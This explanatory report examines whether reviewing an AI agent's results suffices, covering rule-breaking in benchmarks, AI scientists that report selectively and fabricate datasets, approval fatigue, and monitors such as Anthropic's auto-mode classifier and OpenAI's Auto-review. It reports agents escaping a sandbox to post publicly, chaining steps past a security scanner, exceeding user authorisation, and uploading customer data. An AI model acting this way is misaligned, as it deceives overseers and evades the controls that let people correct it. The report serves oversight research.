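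Most of the faults the judge reported seem to be real. A human expert who reviewed 120 runs agreed with 95 per cent of the failures that the automated grading had reported. However, Yu and colleagues had used the same runs to develop the judge, so it could be less accurate on new ones. Cao and colleagues checked all 131 faulty successes in their airline tests by hand and confirmed about 94 to 95 per cent of them.

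These checks are less useful for finding faults that the judges missed. Advani found that AI judges were poor at recognising false claims of success. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65 on tau2-bench, because they relied on confident closing language and did not check what had changed. Cao and colleagues gave their judge the correct answers for each task, which should have helped, but studies that rely on AI judges may still undercount false claims of success.

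The choice of rules can change the pass rate for the same runs. In one version of the regulated customer-service test, agents could submit a customer's request themselves, and 0.8 per cent of GPT-5.4's runs passed both the outcome and process checks. When Yu and colleagues removed the checks on how the agent had submitted the request, 18.3 per cent of the same runs passed.

### Consent and formatting are not the same

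Most of the studies treat a run as faulty if it breaks any rule. Sharma and colleagues show that this can be misleading. In one of their runs, an airline customer asks the agent to cancel duplicate bookings. The agent cancels the right two and gets a perfect score on the test. But it writes to the customer in the same message as a tool call, which its instructions prohibit. It also breaks a rule against subjective comments by remarking that the customer's itinerary now makes more sense, and it fails to look up the bookings again to confirm the cancellations.

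The message format makes no difference to the customer, and few customers would mind the remark. The missing confirmation could matter if a cancellation had failed without an error message. Messages that combined text with a tool call made up 449 of the 723 violations Sharma and colleagues recorded for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they occurred in 128 of its 140 runs. The 83 per cent therefore probably reflects formatting more than anything else. The skipped identity checks by o4-mini were far rarer and far more serious. Sharma and colleagues give some rules more weight in their scores, and they warn that developers alerted to every stylistic slip will soon stop paying attention.

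Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that their method treats all violations alike, so an agent that misstates a refund rule fails just as one that makes a prohibited refund does. The 28 per cent in the patient-advocacy test is lower than most of the other figures but arguably more worrying, because so many of the faults involved sharing medical information without consent. But that figure also includes less serious faults, such as sending appointment details before the clinic had confirmed them.

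Yu and colleagues state that a failed process check in their benchmark is not a finding of legal non-compliance. They based their rules on real regulations, but software engineers, not lawyers, reviewed how the rules applied to each task.

### From simulations to ordinary work

None of these percentages measures how often an agent does hidden damage in an ordinary office, because the researchers chose tasks with many rules or many opportunities for error. Almost half of the patient-advocacy cases belong to the hardest group, and all 47 come from a single platform. Chatrath and colleagues deliberately included many cases with incomplete or contradictory records. Most everyday requests involve fewer permissions and outside parties, so agents would have fewer chances to break a rule.

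The agents in these tests also worked without a human colleague who might have stopped them. Some of the models were old, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, and newer models may follow formatting instructions better. But the patient-advocacy test used models from the summer of 2026, which still broke rules about consent.

A comparison with people would help, but Vasudevan and colleagues have no human baseline. Human advocates may also forget to ask for consent, or stretch an old consent to cover a new clinic. If they do so in a quarter of their successful cases, the agents' rate of 28 per cent would not be a new problem. Vasudevan and colleagues suggest grading the original case files, which record what the human advocates did, in the same way.

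The studies provide good evidence that, on tasks with many procedural rules, a correct outcome is a poor guide to whether the agent followed them. This holds across different tasks, and whether fixed rules or AI judges were used to check the agent's steps, although how often agents broke rules on the way to a correct outcome varies widely.

Ordinary work may also contain faults that none of these methods would count. A benchmark can check only written rules, and only inside its simulated world. Cao and colleagues note that their method misses breaches of experts' unwritten norms. An employee would probably know not to post customer data on an outside debugging site, even if no manual mentioned it. If the billing company had never given its agent such a rule, a grader checking the 200 steps against the agent's instructions could have passed the upload.

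## What does a reviewer find in the trace that the result hides?

In the billing case, an engineer who searched the trace for messages to outside machines would probably find the upload within minutes. But that example is invented, and its fault is easy to recognise. Researchers can measure how much traces help more generally by giving reviewers the same work with and without the trace and counting the faults they find. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) did this in *The more you automate, the less you see* with AI systems that carry out whole research projects, though their reviewer was a language model.

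### Four traps for an AI scientist

Developers use the term "AI scientist" for a system that takes a research topic, comes up with a method, writes the code, runs the experiments and writes a paper. Luo and colleagues tested two from 2025, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. A workshop at a leading machine-learning conference had accepted a paper generated by The AI Scientist v2.

Luo and colleagues invented a puzzle as the research topic, so that it could not have appeared in the models' training data. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the right answer is "accept" or "reject". Under one rule, the answer is "accept" only if the row contains exactly three triangles and an even number of squares, its fourth symbol is red, and its first triangle comes before its first circle. The systems had to develop a program that predicts the answers, test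 it and write up the findings. Because Luo and colleagues controlled the data, they could set a separate trap for each of four faults.

The first fault is choosing an easy benchmark, or standard test. The systems could choose four versions of the puzzle from a list of 20, ranging from easy to very hard. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in over 80 per cent of its selections. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across the difficulty levels until the list included the best known score for each version. It then picked from the easiest level 47 per cent of the time, up from 18 per cent.

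Data leakage occurs when information from the test data gets into a program's development and inflates its score. Luo and colleagues mislabelled 20 or 30 per cent of the test items, so a program without leakage could score no more than about 80 or 70 per cent. Neither system clearly used the test data during development. But The AI Scientist v2 reported 100 per cent in three of its 20 runs, after replacing the supplied data with a smaller set or one it had made itself. Agent Laboratory also made such replacements, and the finished papers often didn't disclose them. Luo and colleagues added this to their list as a fifth fault, dataset fabrication.

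A researcher misuses metrics by reporting whichever measure of success looks best. The systems had two equally good measures, and Luo and colleagues arranged the test data so that one would come out lower. They found no sign that either system chose a measure because it gave a better score. When the instructions listed the shape-based measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that one, even if the other score was better. The AI Scientist v2 sometimes ignored both and reported something else.

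### One run out of five

Both systems showed the last fault, selective reporting, more clearly than the others. Machine-learning researchers usually split their data into three parts. A program learns from the training data, the researchers compare versions of it on the validation data, and they try the best version once on the previously unused test data. If they use the test data to pick the best version, its test score no longer shows how well it would do on new items.

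The reason is partly luck. Suppose an agent tries 20 methods on a test with 100 yes-or-no items, and none is better than guessing. Each method gets 50 right on average, but the best of the 20 will typically get about 59. If a paper reports only the best method, that method will look modestly successful even though its score is due to chance.

Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 both run several experiments and use a language model to choose which one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues gave this model five candidate runs from the same project, ranked from best to worst on training and validation data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the best candidate had the worst test score, and left everything else unchanged. If the model had ignored the test data, its choices would have stayed the same. Agent Laboratory chose the best candidate in 78.5 per cent of trials before the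 reversal and 43.5 per cent after it. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst candidate before the reversal, but did so in 49 per cent of trials afterwards.

The paper that comes out of this process may contain no false statements, since it describes a method and gives the score the method achieved. The trace also contains the scores of the four runs that lost, and shows that the system saw the test results before choosing which run to report. A reader with only the paper cannot tell whether the reported run was the only one or the best of five.

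### What the auditor found

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could detect the faults. For each fault, they collected research projects, half of which contained it. The auditor, a language model, received a task description, the finished paper and rules for recognising that fault. In a second condition, it also received the logs and code. An earlier version of the experiment, from 2025, covered only the original four faults.

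| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 2026 version | 53.7% | 81.5% |
| F1, 2026 version | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy, 2025 version | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| F1, 2025 version | 0.48 | 0.75 |

Accuracy is the share of projects that the auditor judged correctly. Since half the projects had the fault, random guessing would get 50 per cent right. An auditor who saw only the paper did barely better.

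F1 combines two other measures. Precision is the share of the auditor's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of faulty projects that it flags. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 for a perfect auditor and low if either measure is low. On an evenly split set, a coin toss scores about 0.5. The auditor with only the paper scored lower because it missed most of the faults. The 2026 scores imply that it caught roughly a third of them and raised a false alarm on about a quarter of the clean projects. With the logs and code, it caught nearly four in five faults and raised a false alarm on about a sixth of the clean projects.

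Those false alarms would matter more outside the experiment, where fewer projects may have a given fault. If one project in ten had the fault, an auditor with the full records would flag about 22 projects in every 100. Someone would still have to check each of them, and about 14 would be clean.

The gain from 54 to 81.5 per cent is large, but the conditions favoured the auditor. It knew which fault to look for. Data leakage and metric misuse did not occur often enough on their own, so Luo and colleagues planted them, which guaranteed there was something to find. They describe the auditor as a set of guided prompts, not a general-purpose tool. The auditor also received the logs and code together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed. An auditor can often detect leakage from the code alone. The logs probably matter more for detecting selective reporting, because the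 winning run's code does not list the runs that lost.

Some faults are hard to judge even with the full records. In the 2025 version, the auditor with logs and code still wrongly flagged 42 per cent of the clean projects for choosing an unsuitable benchmark. The logs show which benchmark the system chose, but whether it was a good choice depends on the research question. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) also notes that a trace can faithfully record a biased benchmark.

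### Later work on AI research

Other researchers have since reached similar conclusions about papers read on their own. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) warns that if a system invented all its ablation studies, which are experiments that remove one part of a method to see whether it matters, an AI reviewer with only the manuscript could not detect it. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) checked the claims of their own research system against its sources, code and experiments. Between 3.6 and 16.7 per cent of the claims did not match, depending on the task and the kind of evidence. Three competing systems did worse in every comparison, though Wang and colleagues had an interest in showing that their own system was better.

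An auditor can have the trace and still miss the fault in it. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), which introduces a research system of that name, compares how well AI auditors find planted errors in the records of different systems. The auditors did worse with the records of two other systems than with DiscoveryAgent's own, and the drop was larger for weaker auditor models. The comparison again comes from the system's makers, but one of its examples is useful whichever system is better. A coding agent's report had left out a warning that the same validation data was used both to choose the model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the omission. The evidence was in the trace, but it was scattered across separate experiments, and no single record connected it.

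### The fly that stood in for the group

A language model can read thousands of log lines in a few minutes. People read more slowly and get tired, but they may know things about the work that aren't in any log. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary lab tasks. The researchers there run a task and examine the outputs, traces and logs afterwards, rather than watching the agents work.

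In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The accepted method is to compute an average for each fly and then average those values across the group. The agent's final numbers fell within the allowed margin, and the scientists at first believed it had succeeded. When they reviewed how it had worked, they found that it had used one fly to represent all the others. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The numbers were within the margin because that fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed.

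If the lab had checked only the output, the agent would have passed. But its shortcut, like those in the hospital audits, could fail on other data. To see the problem in the trace, a reviewer has to know that biologists compute the average for each fly first. A general-purpose auditor who didn't know this might have found nothing wrong with the steps.

Another of the lab's tasks shows how small such a fault can be. The agent has to label whether a fly's leg is on the ground or in the air at each moment as the fly walks. The programming language Python numbers the first item in a list zero, while MATLAB numbers it one. An agent that passes data between the two without correcting for this can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs without errors, and the graph looks plausible. A reviewer would have to check the numbering where the data passes from one language to the other.

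### How well people find errors

The fieldwork shows that experts can find such faults in a trace, but it doesn't measure how often they do. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. The participants saw one of three summaries of the agent's work: a flowchart of its actions, a written justification with links to the evidence, or a checklist of what a correct answer required, along with the assumptions the agent had made. They could always open the full trace too.

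When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39 per cent of the time with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the written justification and 65 per cent with the checklist. Even with the checklist, they missed about a third of the wrong answers. They took about six and a half minutes per question with the flowchart or the justification, and nearly nine with the checklist. The ranking is uncertain because each percentage is based on only about two dozen judgements and the questions differed between designs.

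Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that they would believe the answer because the steps followed from the plan and seemed logical. Every step in an overview can make sense even when the agent has misread a price in one of them. In an earlier test, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the twelve completed attempts, it couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed.

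Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new interface around the checklist and tried it on another 12 participants. People found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the old interface were.

*From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports better results for a tool called VibeTrace, which shows a coding agent's log as a diagram. Participants answered ten questions about excerpts from real sessions. With the tool, they got 95 per cent right and took 44 seconds per question. With the ordinary log, they got 76 per cent right and took 100 seconds. The tool's makers ran the study. Answering a specific question about a short excerpt is easier than deciding whether anything is wrong in a long trace, which may be why accuracy improved here and not in the web-browsing study.

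None of these studies repeats with human reviewers the comparison that Luo and colleagues made with a language model. Such an experiment would give some people the result alone and others the result with the trace, and plant faults that only the trace reveals. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* proposes nearly the same experiment for AI-generated papers, and suggests measuring how long reviewers take to identify unsupported claims and whether they agree on what went wrong. For now, the evidence that traces help human reviewers comes mostly from individual cases like the flies.

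### Where a mistake begins and where it shows

Benchmarks on locating errors give some idea of how hard the task is for a human reviewer. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) studies agents that operate a computer through its screen. Errors became evident a median of 17 steps after their cause, and most surfaced only at the end of the run. Most errors were wrong decisions rather than wrong clicks. A reviewer who notices a problem at step 60 may have to read back to step 43 to find where it began, past many steps that were sensible given the earlier mistake.

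Most of what the reviewer reads in the trace will be fine. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) examined agents that search for information and write reports. Annotators marked at least one error in 97.3 per cent of the failed runs, but most passages in those runs were sound. The most common passages were those in which an agent was retrieving information, and only 2.9 per cent of these contained an error.

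People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators went through 50 failed runs containing 1,373 steps and marked the faulty steps, giving evidence for each. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.538, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is only moderate, even though the annotators knew that every run had failed and were following instructions to reject vague reasons. A reviewer of ordinary work doesn't know in advance whether there are any mistakes to find.

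High scores on such benchmarks can mislead. The task in *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026) is to find the first faulty step in each of 116 research runs. Someone who always guessed the first step would be right 68.1 per cent of the time, because so many of the agents went wrong on their first tool call. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) uses runs of 20 to 200 steps, closer in length to the billing case, in which people have marked the first mistake.

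### When the reviewer already knows the result is good

A reviewer usually opens the trace after seeing the deliverable, and knowing the result can affect how they judge the steps. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked students to rate other people's decisions made under uncertainty. In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that should relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life, but that kills 8 per cent of patients. The operation succeeds in one version, and the man dies in another. Students rated the decision as better when he survived, although the physician had the same information in both versions. The outcome affected the ratings even though the students who were asked about it agreed that it should not.

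This tendency is called outcome bias. Learning from outcomes is sometimes reasonable, since a bad result can suggest that the decision-maker overlooked something. But Baron and Hershey had told the students everything the decision-maker knew, so the outcome gave them no further information about the quality of the decision.

The experiments did not involve AI agents, but the situation is similar. An engineer who has just watched the repaired billing program produce correct invoices may see the upload as a sensible way to get help with a difficult fault, but would probably judge it more harshly if the repair had failed. One precaution is to have someone judge the consequential steps before they know whether the repair worked.

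### What the reading costs

Passi and Singh cite a system of five cooperating agents that had to find which two American presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer the question. Reading them all would take about half an hour. Someone with a list of birthplaces and a map could check the answer in less time.

Asking the agent to explain itself is a poor substitute for a proper audit, according to Passi and Singh, though it would be quicker. The explanation can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect, and a coherent one may only make the reviewer more confident.

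Reading the trace takes time that the reviewer could use to check the deliverable. In the hour and forty minutes it takes to read all 200 steps of the billing repair, the engineer could run the repaired program on several hundred old invoices and perhaps discover that it still rounds refunds incorrectly. If the company cares mainly about correct invoices, the tests may well be the better use of the time, even though they would never reveal the upload.

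The engineer could instead skip the file reads and search the trace for steps that send data outside the company, which would quickly find the upload. The same search would not have helped the biologists, because their agent's shortcut was an ordinary calculation on the lab's own data. They found it only by following how the agent got from the recordings to the average.

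## Do approvals and AI monitors count as review of the steps?

The billing company might not need anyone to read the trace if each step had passed a check as it happened. The engineer may have clicked "yes" when the agent asked to run the upload command. Or a monitor, an AI model that reads an agent's steps and blocks or flags some of them, may have allowed the command. In either case the log would contain an approval, and the company might count the step as reviewed.

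*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) treats reviewing an agent's code and approving its actions as two separate jobs, though the same developer often does both within one task. According to the paper, researchers know little about whether developers who review the code carefully also look closely at the actions they approve.

### Approving commands, rejecting plans

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate for prompts at 93 per cent and attributed this to approval fatigue, in which people who have answered many prompts stop paying close attention to them.

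The 97 per cent alone is weak evidence of fatigue. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, and an attentive person would approve nearly all of those. OpenAI's automated reviewer doesn't get tired, yet it approves about 99 per cent of the requests it receives.

The gap between prompts and plans also has more than one explanation. Users do seem to pay more attention to plans, which is consistent with where they tend to interrupt the agent. But they may also reject a sound plan because they wanted something else, whereas few people have preferences about how an agent lists the files in a folder. A test of whether people notice dangerous commands would have to include some.

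### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran either way.

The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode's classifier, the model that allows or blocks actions in place of the user, and it blocked 937, or 89 per cent. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. The other figures in this table follow by subtraction.

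| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this study, people caught very few of the commands that the classifier missed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. Of the 116 commands that got past the classifier, testers caught about 5 per cent.

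People also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline is better evidence of fatigue than the 97 per cent, but Anthropic doesn't report how many testers reached 50 prompts, and those who did may have been hastier than the rest. In the billing repair, the main agent alone could produce more than 40 prompts, so if the upload came late in the run, the engineer would have been answering prompts for some time.

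Anthropic was testing its own product when it produced these results, and it published them in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The testers had no code, customers or job of their own at risk, and an engineer guarding a live database might read more closely. A classifier could score 100 per cent by blocking everything, but indiscriminate blocking is unlikely to explain auto mode's high score, because it blocked only 0.4 per cent of harmless actions in Anthropic's earlier test on 10,000 real tool calls by its staff. The gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is probably too wide for these doubts to reverse the ranking, but 13.6 per cent is not a reliable estimate for people protecting their own systems.

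Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only sessions from users who had agreed to share their data. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of sessions in auto mode.

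Users in that comparison chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have given the agent different work. Every session in the sample had already triggered a flag, so neither percentage applies to ordinary use. But the manual sessions show that serious harm can happen even when a person has permitted the command, either by clicking yes or by setting a rule that allowed it.

### What a logged click shows

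An engineer who reads every approval prompt may still not learn enough to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts show commands but not their effects on the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The paper analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and found that the user's role in reviewing actions was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt gave too little information to support a decision, and some reports involved both problems.

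The billing engineer might have seen a command that sends a log file to an outside address. They would recognise the danger only if they already knew that the file contained customer data, or if they opened it. A prompt that shows only the command gives them no reason to open the file.

Many approvals also come before the step exists. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules allow any command, and many more allow anything that runs through Python or a similar program, which is nearly as broad. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had allowed every command that begins with "python". Someone who sets such a rule approves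 commands the agent has not yet written, so they can't have examined those commands.

A logged click shows that a person made a decision, but not that they examined anything first. If a company counted each approval as a review, it would have to count all 910 testers who approved the dangerous command as having reviewed it. Some may have read the command and misjudged it, and others may never have looked at it, but their log entries would be identical.

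A person may examine a step before approving it, like the Claude Code developer who at first read every prompt and often said no. To claim that this happened for a particular step, a company needs some evidence besides the approval itself, such as a note of what the person checked.

### Monitors that judge one step at a time

Auto mode handles the prompts that people find tiresome by sorting an agent's steps before the classifier receives any. Anthropic lets file reads and searches run unchecked because they change nothing, and edits inside the project folder because developers can inspect and reverse them later. Commands, web fetches and calls to subagents go to the classifier unless a narrow user rule allows them.

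In the billing case, the classifier would therefore receive at most 35 of the main agent's 120 steps: 25 commands, six web fetches and four subagent calls. The other 85 would run unchecked by any person or monitor. The subagents' 80 steps are sorted the same way. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode in the main agent overrides any permission setting of a subagent's own.

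For each step it checks, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls. Anthropic's engineers did this so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and so that instructions hidden in a web page could not reach it. The classifier first gives a one-word answer, and is instructed to block if in doubt. If the answer is to block, the same model checks the step again, reasoning through the case before it decides.

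When the classifier blocks a step, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about one session in ten included a block.

Auto mode would quite likely have stopped the billing agent's upload. Anthropic lists sending code or secrets to outside parties among the actions the classifier should never approve. In a similar example adapted from Anthropic's incident log, an agent tried to share a script for debugging by posting it on an outside site. In another incident, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

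The classifier did less well on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, missing 17 per cent of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, asking an agent to clean up a code change does not authorise it to overwrite the change's history. Apollo Research, a safety company, has since helped Anthropic strengthen the classifier by attacking it with invented cases, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

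Anthropic writes that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The tester study suggests that few people approve so carefully, but a company that has such an engineer and a critical system might reasonably keep the approval prompts on.

OpenAI's equivalent for Codex, Auto-review, sends even fewer steps to the monitor. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, make edits and run commands without asking. When it wants to do something outside, such as contact a website, a second agent decides whether it may. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

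| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox, without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the second agent, which approved | 713 |
| Refused, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With Auto-review, the user faces three prompts instead of the 720 that manual approval would have required. Nearly 93 per cent of the actions reached neither a person nor the second agent, and OpenAI confirms in its documentation that routine actions inside the sandbox don't trigger a review. The second agent approved 99 per cent of real requests, but this need not mean that it would approve anything, because in tests it refused about 90 per cent of invented cases in which Codex had overstepped. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security, and that an agent hiding its intentions could act inside the sandbox, where the second agent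 would have nothing to review.

### Monitors that read the whole session

A monitor that judges each step separately can also miss harm that builds up over several. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for long periods. In one session, it got past a security scanner through a series of steps that could each look acceptable alone. In another, it was told to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then posted them on a public site.

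OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the session as it develops. If the monitor detects signs that the agent is getting around a restriction, it can pause the session and prompt the user to review it, and the user can let the work continue if the alarm is false. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

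Monitors of this kind usually have more to read, including the agent's reasoning. In tests for OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), monitors that could read a model's reasoning, or everything it wrote, were substantially more informative than monitors limited to its actions. Anthropic found the opposite for auto mode, where adding the agent's messages and tool results made the classifier worse at spotting actions that went too far. But Anthropic was checking whether the user had authorised a particular action, while OpenAI's tests covered a wide range of behaviour, such as what a model does with an impossible task. Anthropic regards the two approaches as complementary.

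OpenAI's *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* (March 2026) describes the largest published example of session monitoring. The company reported that it monitored 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic with GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most powerful models at the time. The monitor had access to everything the agent had read, done and reasoned. Over five months it covered tens of millions of sessions, and OpenAI escalated about 1,000 of them to people.

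"Tens of millions" means at least ten million, so the share of sessions that reached a person can be estimated as follows:

1,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000

At most about one in 10,000 sessions reached a person through the monitor, and the share would be smaller if the total number of sessions were larger. Employees may have read other sessions in the course of their work. If the people who received the flagged sessions read only the suspicious parts, they examined an even smaller share of the steps. Such a company could truthfully report that a monitor covered 99.9 per cent of the work and that people covered 0.01 per cent of it.

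A low share of sessions reaching human reviewers is not necessarily a fault, because a good filter should send them very few if almost all sessions are harmless. Outsiders can only tell whether the filter is good if they know what it missed, and GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* finds that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes enough to judge. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged everything that employees had independently reported, but this is weak evidence if employees noticed only the obvious cases. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag invented attacks, but later filters can discard those flags, and it does not report how many of the attacks reach a human reviewer.

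GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, wants companies to publish the share of model outputs they monitor, the share of simulated attacks that reach human reviewers, and the share of those that the reviewers escalate. The monitoring it examines also happens after the agent has acted. Such a monitor could have alerted the billing company to the upload, but only after the customer data had reached the debugging site.

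The coverage figure also depends on which activity the company counts. The 99.9 per cent applied to internal coding traffic, which is only part of what OpenAI's agents do. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring had not covered all training runs and other uses of its models with tools. The company now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). For its Astra model, it requires monitoring of all use with tools.

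In the new system, small detectors check the model's internal activity as it generates each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power the monitored work needs. By the time it released Astra in September, OpenAI described its internal monitoring of the model as universal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company also extended this kind of monitoring to customers. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review the action before the agent continues.

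Monitors can miss things, and people can fail to act on what monitors find. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a cybersecurity monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI on 27 June, and that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the break-in. Like an approval click, an alert doesn't show that a person examined what prompted it.

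### Is monitoring a kind of review?

OpenAI named its monitoring product Auto-review, and Anthropic writes that an automated check reviews each action in place of the user. There is a good argument for calling this review. People review steps to find the bad ones, and in the tester study the monitor found more than six times as many bad steps as people did and performed as well late in a session as early on. It would be odd for a company to count a step as reviewed when a tired engineer approved it but not when a more reliable check did.

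That argument shows that a click deserves less credit than it usually gets, but not that monitoring counts as review. Monitoring differs from review partly in what it checks for. Auto mode's classifier checks whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. Those criteria would have given no grounds for blocking the biologists' agent when it used one fly to represent the group. A company that calls its steps reviewed because auto mode allowed them is claiming they were checked for errors that the classifier wasn't designed to find.

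Developers could answer this objection by building monitors that look for more, as Luo and colleagues' auditor of AI-written papers did. They might give a future monitor information about how biologists average their data.

Even with a better monitor, no person would have examined the step or be able to answer for it. If an engineer reads the upload command and allows it, the company can later ask what they knew and why they thought it was safe. If auto mode allows it at the first stage, the monitor gives only a one-word answer with no reasoning behind it. The people who chose the monitor and wrote its rules can answer for those decisions, but they never considered this upload.

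If a monitor made no mistakes, the company would have little reason to make engineers read the steps, and they could sensibly spend their time on the invoices instead. But the company still couldn't truthfully say that a person had read the steps, or tell a customer who had looked at the upload. Monitoring is therefore better described as a separate safeguard, with its own line in the company's reporting, even where it protects customers better than people do.

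A monitor can lead to process review when it pauses a session and a person examines the steps that caused the alarm. This uses people's time far better than 720 prompts would. However, the pause usually ends with another yes-or-no question, which the user can answer without examining anything. Fewer prompts may not prevent this, because testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early in a session. But those prompts looked like all the others, and people may read more carefully after an alarm.

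## When is checking the result enough?

Reading traces, answering prompts and running monitors all take time or money. A company that wanted correct invoices and got them may reasonably ask whether it also needs to know how the agent produced them.

### The case for judging results

People delegate work because they want the result. If a train ticket has the right date, route and price, the order in which the agent compared timetables doesn't affect the journey.

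Following the steps also uses up the time the agent was supposed to save. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that oversight can be burdensome enough to undermine the main reason for using agents, their ability to work on their own. Even a person who sees every tool call may miss the one consequential call among hundreds, according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agent research.

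Several people who build or manage agents hold versions of this view. In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, a chief technology officer at the networking company Extreme Networks writes that "humans should be focused on evaluating outcomes" instead of reviewing every action. Anthropic writes in its February study that "effective oversight doesn't require approving every action" as long as someone can intervene when it matters. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, the software engineer Addy Osmani describes "management by exception", in which a system sends work to many agents and a person mostly steps in when things go wrong.

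StrongDM, a security software company, goes much further. McCarthy (2026) writes in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that one of his StrongDM team's rules is "Code must not be reviewed by humans".

Few of these people would trust an agent from the first day. In jedi.be's *AI Manager Styles*, Patrick Debois describes developers who start by approving every tool call and stop after seeing the agent handle a hundred file edits correctly. They then review deliverables, and later they may leave that to automated tests too. Their confidence in checking only results therefore comes partly from steps they watched earlier. For security-sensitive code, Debois recommends going back to approving every action.

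### What managers of people watch

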